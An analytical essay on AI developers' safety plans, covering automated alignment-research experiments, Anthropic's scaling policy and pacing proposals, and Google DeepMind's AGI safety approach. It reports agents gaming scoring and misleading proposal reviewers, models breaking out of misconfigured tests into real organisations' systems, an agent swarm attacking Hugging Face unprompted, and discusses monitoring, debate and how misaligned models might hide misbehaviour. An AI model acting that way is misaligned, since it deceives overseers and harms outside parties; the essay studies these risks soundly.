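Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers worked on seven of the ten failures and produced 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the AI score is the best of roughly 150. A more even test compared 30 AI runs that started from a human idea with 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well.

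One smaller experiment comes closer to what Bowman has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures.

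The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

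The larger limitation is that all ten failures already had good tests. Chen and colleagues left out scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise work that people can't easily check) because success at it is hard to judge, yet Bowman calls it the central pillar of the alignment work in his first chapter. Anthropic published the study on its blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's more cautious title fits the evidence better. Anthropic reports only early positive signals, and notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

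Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had no numerical score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

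They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing setup, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they gave up good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

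AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws during the work. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, showed most of the same failures, though that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample, and only the one about personas is close to safety research. The graders were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team that designed the study were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the scores were so far below acceptance that bias alone probably doesn't explain them. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

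The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, most likely because the tasks were of different kinds. Agents do well when they can check each attempt against a score, but poorly when they have to judge what counts as good evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research depends on such judgement more than capability research does, because a developer can't safely give a powerful system a real chance to cause harm and see what it does. They also expect the agents' mistakes to be hard to find, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Even AIs that aren't scheming could therefore produce a convincing but false case for safety. In most sciences later work corrects such errors, but here the developer might deploy the system before that happens.

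How much safety research a developer can do during its lead depends on how much of that research AI can speed up. Suppose AI makes the easily scored half ten times as fast, while the other half continues at human speed. Safety research overall then goes only about 1.8 times as fast, and a four-month pause yields a little over seven months of research instead of forty. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A rival that keeps working on capability during those four months could therefore gain more from its AI researchers than the developer that paused.

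## Anthropic's policy on slowing down when it is ahead

Bowman wrote his checklist as an individual. Anthropic set out its position as a company in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic AI risks first published in September 2023. Until 2026 the policy included a pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of AI Safety Levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures can't keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

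This pledge was never as firm as it looked. It appeared to hold whatever rivals did, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the later change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

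Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update so far. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on where those competitors stand.

### The lead clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to slowing down in some cases when it is ahead. The commitment applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The commitment holds "until and unless we no longer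 believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic's change log lists no change to this clause since February.

A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and any sustained pace it has seen without such help. In the second case, automated research must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one, so if better chips and methods together normally multiply effective computing power by nine in a year, they would have to multiply it by about 81.

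Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count steady or slowing overall progress, even if progress would be far slower without AI. AI could therefore do a large share of the research without triggering the clause. Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and checked by an editor. If that part was the threshold for automated research, whether the clause applies now depends only on Anthropic's judgement of its lead.

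Anthropic doesn't define a "significant" lead. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival that keeps a steady pace. If any lead of more than one month is significant, Anthropic could pause for about five months before the commitment lapsed. If only a lead of more than five months is significant, the commitment would lapse after about one month.

The need for clear evidence narrows the clause further. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that a rival may keep its best system private. If Anthropic can't tell what a rival has, it has no clear evidence of being alone, and the commitment doesn't apply.

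When the clause does apply, the developer should be able to argue that even a team backed by a leading state could not do much more harm by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. By then AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

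Anthropic makes two other commitments that depend on what competitors do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a similar argument for safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay.

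None of these commitments covers the case where a less careful rival is close behind. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments leave out, but it did not promise to do so.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. This is one of two new duties it has taken on that don't depend on its rivals. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Its plans for the automation of research include unconventional projects to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees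 or AI systems.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that it reached this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal covered only the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

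The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, including all those that do large-scale research autonomously. Anthropic has to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that severe, undetected misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, questioned Anthropic's reporting methods but agreed that the risk is low.

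The reports matter most if Anthropic decides to go ahead despite a high overall risk, on the grounds that rivals would create much of that risk anyway. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

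Otherwise the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Outsiders can therefore learn how Anthropic justified a decision to continue, but they can't block it.

### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

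Anthropic changed the policy mainly because it cannot control the overall risk by itself. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

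Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of costly choices, including delaying the company's Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a commercial loss, but it doesn't show that the company would stop with a rival close behind.

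As Calvin points out, the main change is that Anthropic now only has to conclude that its lead is too small before training a model that its safeguards can't handle. Under the old policy, it would first have had to rewrite a public commitment. The change matters less than it first appears, though, because Anthropic had already warned that it might drop the pledge and could well have done so under pressure.

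Another weakness of the new clause is that it can bind only a company that is clearly ahead. If every developer adopted it and two were tied for the lead, neither would have to stop.

### Asking the whole industry to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic began to argue publicly for a way to slow every leading developer at once. Its essay *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If the trend continues far enough, an AI system could design and develop its own successor, which the essay calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic doesn't think this is inevitable, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

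Scientific American quotes the essay's main recommendation, that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". This could give social institutions and alignment research time to catch up. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to discuss the problem with lawmakers over the following months.

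Critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down* also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought Anthropic was promoting an option it didn't plan to take because it was preparing to go public.

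Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Rivals would catch up, but the frontier would not advance. Howard opposes slowing down, but said a company should do this if it believed its own warnings. His proposal would use up the whole lead, and it works only if each new leader accepts the same rule.

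Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

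He said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because researchers would have learned little by studying the models of that time, which couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how training goes wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

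Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* adds that they would have their own badges and laptops, and the right to publish findings without the company censoring them.
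2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government support, including an exemption from competition law.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for an agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

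Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself. Evaluators could show rivals that Anthropic was keeping a promise to slow down, but the company would still have to make that promise.

The extra time in Amodei's plan would come mostly from coordination. If all the leading American companies slow down together, none of them loses ground to the others. They would still lose ground to China. Amodei later estimated that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a one-year American delay would erase that lead, and a two-year delay would put American companies behind. The plan therefore needs China to slow down as well, or restrictions on chip exports to widen the gap.

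The column in The New Indian Express doubts that the restrictions would be enough. It draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. The laggard stops doing this if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it is short of chips. On this view, Amodei should have given more than one sentence to sharing evidence of danger with China.

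The column also questions his comparison with SALT, the Cold War talks that limited nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions.

### How companies and governments responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Altman's promise matched the one step that Anthropic took alone, while the other two steps depended on governments.

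President Trump rejected a slowdown, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", and within three days of Amodei's essay he had called fear of AI a hoax. His administration accepted some smaller measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The White House had also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China's state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

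In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's role. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He also questioned whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all.

Employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for groundwork that would make it possible to slow AI development later. The letter does not ask for a slowdown now. It uses "pacing" instead of older terms such as "pause" and doesn't spell out the full existential threat. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he would have been more explicit, but he thinks the wording is about the best available compromise between what a letter can say and who will sign it.

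### What Anthropic paused in 2026

That summer, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken out of misconfigured tests and into the systems of real organisations. It announced both measures in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These pauses affected particular kinds of testing and training, whereas OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run.

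A larger delay followed in November. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and raise its alignment standards.

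Accounts of this delay differ. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The reports that give dates instead describe a later start to pre-training, which would probably also delay a release.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security and monitoring, and Mathur reports that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. The company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests it still had much work to do to protect its lead from theft.

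Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, a six-week standstill would use up half the lead. The loss may be smaller because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and preparing the next one, although it now has fewer people to do so. Investors didn't seem alarmed. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reports that shares in Anthropic, which had recently listed on the stock market, were up 8%.

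The company also introduced a 14-day wait between training a new model and using it for research on the next model's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This partly matches Howard's proposal, but each wait lasts only two weeks.

Amodei wants a law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for any much more capable model, with an exception for safety work. If a developer finishes such a model every four months, this would keep the newest one out of capability research for half to three quarters of the time, compared with about 12% for a 14-day wait.

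Amodei proposed four other principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, and accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he left the thresholds for a qualified agency to set and described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

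Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because job candidates and customers value them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate.

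Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If the company believes that, it has a strong reason to count only a large lead as "significant", which would make its promise to delay expire sooner.

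## Google DeepMind's approach: prepare for the next few steps in capability

Anthropic's promise to delay depends on how far behind its rivals are. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, focuses on what AI will be able to do next and whether the safety work will be ready. Its extended abstract does not specify the length of any lead or propose a pause in AI development.

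Shah and colleagues warn that if one careless developer races ahead, restraint by the others may achieve little, and that competition could lower safety standards everywhere. They leave these problems to governance, which they consider at least as important as technical work but outside the paper's scope. Their approach therefore addresses how to make systems safe, but not how a developer would find the time to do so if rivals were close behind.

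The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. With most technologies, developers can release a product, watch for problems and fix them, but that doesn't work for harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to use theory to rule out the possibility that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But safeguards designed long before a danger appears may address the wrong problem. Shah and colleagues therefore work on dangers they can already see coming and defer the more speculative ones.

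### Four assumptions about how AI will develop

The extended abstract sets out four assumptions. The body of the paper adds a fifth, that developers will keep using today's basic methods of learning and search with ever more data and compute.

The first of the four is that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. Chess programs passed the best players long ago, and the strongest program would now be expected to win about 99% of the time against the highest-rated human in history. Shah and colleagues see no reason in principle why more general skills should stop at human level. Once AI systems exceed that level, people will be unable to supervise them unaided, so AI will have to help. Shah and colleagues believe AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that goes into AI safety.

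They also find it plausible that AGI will arrive by 2030, although they are very uncertain about the date. They therefore want "anytime" mitigations, meaning safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly whenever they were needed. This favours methods that fit how companies already train and run their models. Mathematical theories of how AI agents behave might give stronger guarantees but could take many years to develop, so they support this research as a long-term bet and leave it out of their main approach.

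The third assumption is that AI research could accelerate once AI does much of it. The paper's evidence for this is weaker than the later estimates that Chan and colleagues used. For computer chess, the ratio of λ to β was 0.83, below the value of 1 at which progress would speed up by itself. In four other fields, the typical estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues conclude only that acceleration is plausible enough to prepare for.

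The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general AI capability won't make large, sudden jumps as long as the inputs to AI progress (compute, data and research effort) grow fairly gradually. The approach depends heavily on this assumption because it lets DeepMind prepare for the next few steps without first solving the problems of arbitrarily powerful AI.

### Continuous in inputs, sudden in time

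Progress can be very fast even if capabilities improve smoothly as inputs grow. Suppose that each doubling of inputs raises a model's score on some broad test by five points. If inputs double once a year, the score rises by five points a year. If AI researchers then make inputs double every month, it rises by five points a month. A developer that tests its models after every doubling still sees the score rise five points at a time, and can check at each step whether its safeguards still work.

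The evidence that capability improves in small steps is fairly good. One study cited in the paper predicted a model's average performance across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. Two of these, involving GPT-3 and GPT-4, came with roughly ten times more training compute. DeepMind can cope with some surprises if they are rare, moderate in size and confined to narrow skills.

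The paper also notes that this could fail if someone outside the company discovers a better way to prompt or equip a model that is already public. Its users would then suddenly have abilities that the developer had never tested for safety.

DeepMind already relies on continuity when it decides which tests to run. Rohin Shah, who leads its AGI safety and alignment team, explained this while giving his own views in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. DeepMind sets the score that triggers concern well below the level it considers dangerous. If a model scored below that mark a month ago, its successor is unlikely to have reached the dangerous level since, so the company doesn't need to repeat every test of dangerous capabilities before each release. A model's tendency to behave badly is less predictable, because small changes late in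 training can have large effects. Shah therefore thinks that if a safety case depends on a model's good behaviour, the developer should test that behaviour before every release.

If models improve ten times as fast, DeepMind must either test ten times as often or leave a gap ten times as large below the dangerous level. Continuous progress ensures that warning signs appear before the danger does, but DeepMind may still have little time to act on them.

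### Two lines of defence

DeepMind's first defence against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intended. The second is to limit the harm if that training fails. The company treats the model like an employee who might be working against it, restricting what the model can reach and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues caution against using the monitoring results to train the model, since it might learn to hide bad behaviour.

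Shah expects DeepMind to rely mainly on the second line in the medium term, when it has to argue that its Gemini models are safe to use inside the company. But the second line can't do everything the first can. The long-term hope described in the paper is bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems design and align their successors better than people could. An aligned model will do this as well as it can. Restrictions can prevent a misaligned model from doing severe damage, but they can't make it do good research, and subtle sabotage of new research may be hard to detect.

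This matters for any plan that uses a lead for automated safety research. A developer with strong safeguards but an untrustworthy model might be safe for now, yet unable to rely on the model's work when building the next one.

### Amplified oversight

To train a model to behave well, a developer must be able to recognise good behaviour. This gets harder once the model's knowledge exceeds that of the people judging it. Amplified oversight uses AI to help people judge a model's answers. It aims for judgements as good as those of a person who understood all the model's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to think about it. Those reasons include habits from training that the model couldn't put into words.

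Easy tasks don't need this help. A computer can check some answers automatically, and for other tasks, people can write examples for the model to imitate. When good examples take too much work to write, people can compare the model's answers instead, since judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. Companies already train models on such comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

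Eventually even judging becomes too hard. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check whether a contract of several thousand pages achieves what the client wanted. But a second AI could look for flaws and show the lawyers the few lines that matter. When OpenAI researchers tested a version of this on code, an AI critic helped human reviewers catch more bugs.

The critic may also be wrong or dishonest, so the next step is debate. Two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the copy that wins. If one copy hides a flaw in its answer, the other can win by exposing it. The judge follows only one debate, even though there are ten billion possible debates if each claim allows ten objections and the debate lasts ten rounds. The debaters have to consider the other possible debates when they choose their claims, because an opponent can attack a weak claim wherever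 it appears.

In a mathematical version of this idea, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so would take impractically long.

Real debaters won't play perfectly, and debate works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to refute one. Researchers have reduced some of the difficulties. The original theory gave the honest debater unlimited computing power, while a later version lets it argue efficiently even if its opponent's computing power is unlimited. A dishonest debater could also claim one thing in one line of argument and the opposite in another. Cross-examination addresses this by letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and then ask whether a claim is true. The debater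 can then use the answer in the main debate to expose a contradiction.

Obfuscated arguments remain a problem for debate. A debater can break a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is wrong, and neither side may know which one. If there are a hundred smaller claims and the honest debater has to pick one at random to challenge, it finds the error only 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees a long argument with no visible flaw.

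Even if every judgement used in training is correct, a model can learn the wrong goal if that goal leads to the same behaviour during training as the right one. For example, a model that DeepMind rewards for good code might learn to aim at getting its code accepted. The difference might show only when the model has the access to get bad code accepted without review. DeepMind plans to search for situations in which the model fails and train it on those too. Since careful oversight is expensive, cheaper systems would monitor routine work and send suspicious cases for closer review.

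Shah also describes a method that doesn't depend on catching the model cheating. A model might write easy tests for a program and then write poor code that passes them. In ordinary training, the reward for passing also reinforces the choice of easy tests. DeepMind researchers instead rewarded each step separately, according to how useful an overseer expected it to be, so writing easy tests didn't earn the model any reward later. However, an overseer may reject a brilliant step that it doesn't understand. If people had trained the Go program AlphaGo by grading its moves, it might never have played better than they did.

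That lost performance is part of the safety tax. But Shah guesses that the method might currently even improve a model's abilities, because it shows more precisely which steps were good. The method would also need much more human input.

### Looking three months to five years ahead

Shah says his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the problem. It asks which dangers could become important in that time and whether DeepMind is ready for them. If it isn't, the responses he mentions are "possibly slowing down, or pausing development, or talking to governments". Under this approach, DeepMind might give up part of any lead it had if its safety work fell behind, whatever the lead's size.

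One example of the longer planning is chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Today's models can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in sequence without writing any down, so on a hard problem some of their reasoning has to appear in the text. Shah's median guess is that monitoring it will stay useful for about four or five years. His team is already planning the broader safeguards that would have to replace it.

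Preparing for the next few steps would be much harder if AI accelerated capability work. Suppose a step in capability takes six months and the safety work for it takes four, so DeepMind never has to wait. If AI then makes capability work ten times as fast, each step takes about 18 days, and safety work has to go almost seven times as fast to keep up. If AI speeds up only half of the safety work tenfold, that work goes 1.8 times as fast overall, and DeepMind has to wait about seven weeks at every step. Three such waits would use up most of a six-month lead. Starting safety work earlier would shorten the waits, but only for problems the team had foreseen.

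Shah expects the safety work to keep up fairly well. He thinks most alignment research is ordinary machine-learning experiments, so an AI that can speed up capability research should also speed up alignment research if the company gives it enough compute. He therefore sees little need to prepare for automated safety research now. The 2026 experiments with AI researchers support his view only for problems with clear scores, which the harder parts of alignment may lack.

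He worries more about governance. It requires different skills from AI research, and officials may be unwilling or unable to use AI to work faster. A developer might then need its lead to give governments time to act, even if its own researchers were ready.

He also thinks the acceleration will be more gradual than many people expect. The first systems able to replace AI researchers may reason clumsily and cost more than the people they replace. As they become cheaper, progress would speed up over years, not months. He sees an AI that only writes code as closer to a new scientific instrument, because it doesn't supply ideas across the whole field.

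To detect a real acceleration, he would watch a score that combines many benchmarks, which DeepMind researchers developed with the research group Epoch AI. He described its rise as roughly a straight line. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, using data up to December 2025. This weakens the case for expecting the score to keep rising at a constant rate. It doesn't show that AI was already driving its own progress, since even in early 2026 AI led very little of Anthropic's research.

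### Who could decide to slow down

Shah's team can recommend that DeepMind not release a model, but can't block a release. If Shah saw a serious problem, he would take it to his manager, Anca Dragan, who could pass the recommendation further up. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could overrule them. Shah doesn't think a safety team needs a veto over its own company, and sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

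He also opposes firm public commitments, partly because the best safety measures keep changing. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to add alignment papers to a model's training data so the model could help with alignment research. Many now prefer to remove such papers, since they might teach a misaligned model how to evade its safeguards. He also doubts that commitments bind anyone, and cites Anthropic's habit of weakening its own. He would rather have outside auditors with enough access and expertise to judge what a company does.

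Auditors could tell the public that DeepMind was unprepared, but they couldn't make it stop. Shah acknowledges that companies care a lot about launching models quickly. A new model also has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. A recommendation to pause would compete with the push to launch and these other requirements, and DeepMind would have no fixed threshold of the kind the AI 2040 roadmap proposes.

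Shah wants evidence to settle the question of a global pause. He thinks the main obstacle is that people disagree about whether AI is likely to take over. He also thinks researchers should keep checking whether each next step is safe, and when he gave the interview, he thought the next one was safe. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, partly because companies train models on tasks that last days or weeks. Such training might teach a model to cheat on tasks of that length, which is very different from a long-term ambition to take control.

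The most important evidence might come late. Shah concedes that a misaligned system could behave well until it was powerful enough for misbehavior to succeed. He hopes that safety methods tested on weaker systems will still work at that point, and that monitoring would catch earlier attempts. But if DeepMind waits for proof of danger, it may have little of its lead left by the time it learns that it should have paused. Hassabis has supported Amodei's call to slow down, and if rivals joined in, DeepMind might lose less of its lead by pausing earlier.

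### Does the approach need too many things to go right?

Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls DeepMind's plan the best he knows of from a leading AI company. But he argues that it depends on eight conditions and fails if any of them is false. He also objects that it mostly leaves out concrete details about the behavior of much more capable systems.

His argument has force even if each condition looks likely to be true. If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 43% (0.9⁸). For a 90% chance overall, each would need to be almost 99% likely.

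The conditions are probably not independent, though. For instance, researchers are more likely to notice problems in time if AI progress is gradual. With eight conditions at 90% each, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail at once, to 90%, if they all hold or fail together. The true figure is probably above 43%, since many of the same facts would help or hurt several conditions.

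Some conditions can also be met in more than one way. Dickens points out that bootstrapping could work if developers align the first AI that does the research, if its misalignment is easy to spot, or if it doesn't need to be aligned. Three independent routes with a 50% chance each would give an 88% chance that at least one works. Shah and colleagues would probably discount the last route, given their doubts about research by a misaligned model.

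A false assumption also doesn't always lead to disaster. If today's methods stall before AI becomes dangerous, much of DeepMind's safety research will lose its value, but there will also be less need for it. The company can also change its approach when it sees that an assumption has failed. The 43% calculation treats the plan as a fixed sequence, whereas Shah describes a plan that his team keeps revising. Revision takes time, however, so this reply is weakest when progress is fastest or rivals are close.

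### No plan for a sudden jump or for superintelligence

Mowshowitz accepts that DeepMind should plan mainly for gradual progress. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, he argues that it also needs a plan in case an experiment unexpectedly produces a huge jump in capability. He describes the present plan as pushing "the big red alarm button". He wants companies to make firm commitments in advance about who may push it, when they must, and what happens next, because there will be little time and strong pressure to carry on.

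Shah's case against commitments doesn't fully address this. It is a good reason to avoid promising a particular safety technique years ahead. But DeepMind could decide now who has the authority to stop a training run and who must approve its restart, whatever techniques it is using by then. Even if it revised those rules later, the people in charge would not have to invent them during an emergency.

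The paper explicitly leaves out the dangers specific to superintelligence. Shah defends this by saying it would be "sheer hubris" to claim that anyone had already identified every problem, let alone solved them all. One of his examples is anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people should conclude from existing as the particular observers they are. An AI is a different kind of observer from a human, so even a perfectly aligned one might reach different conclusions from the same evidence. People would then have to decide whether to let it settle such questions. Shah expects problems like this to arise before superintelligence and wants to deal with them as they come up.

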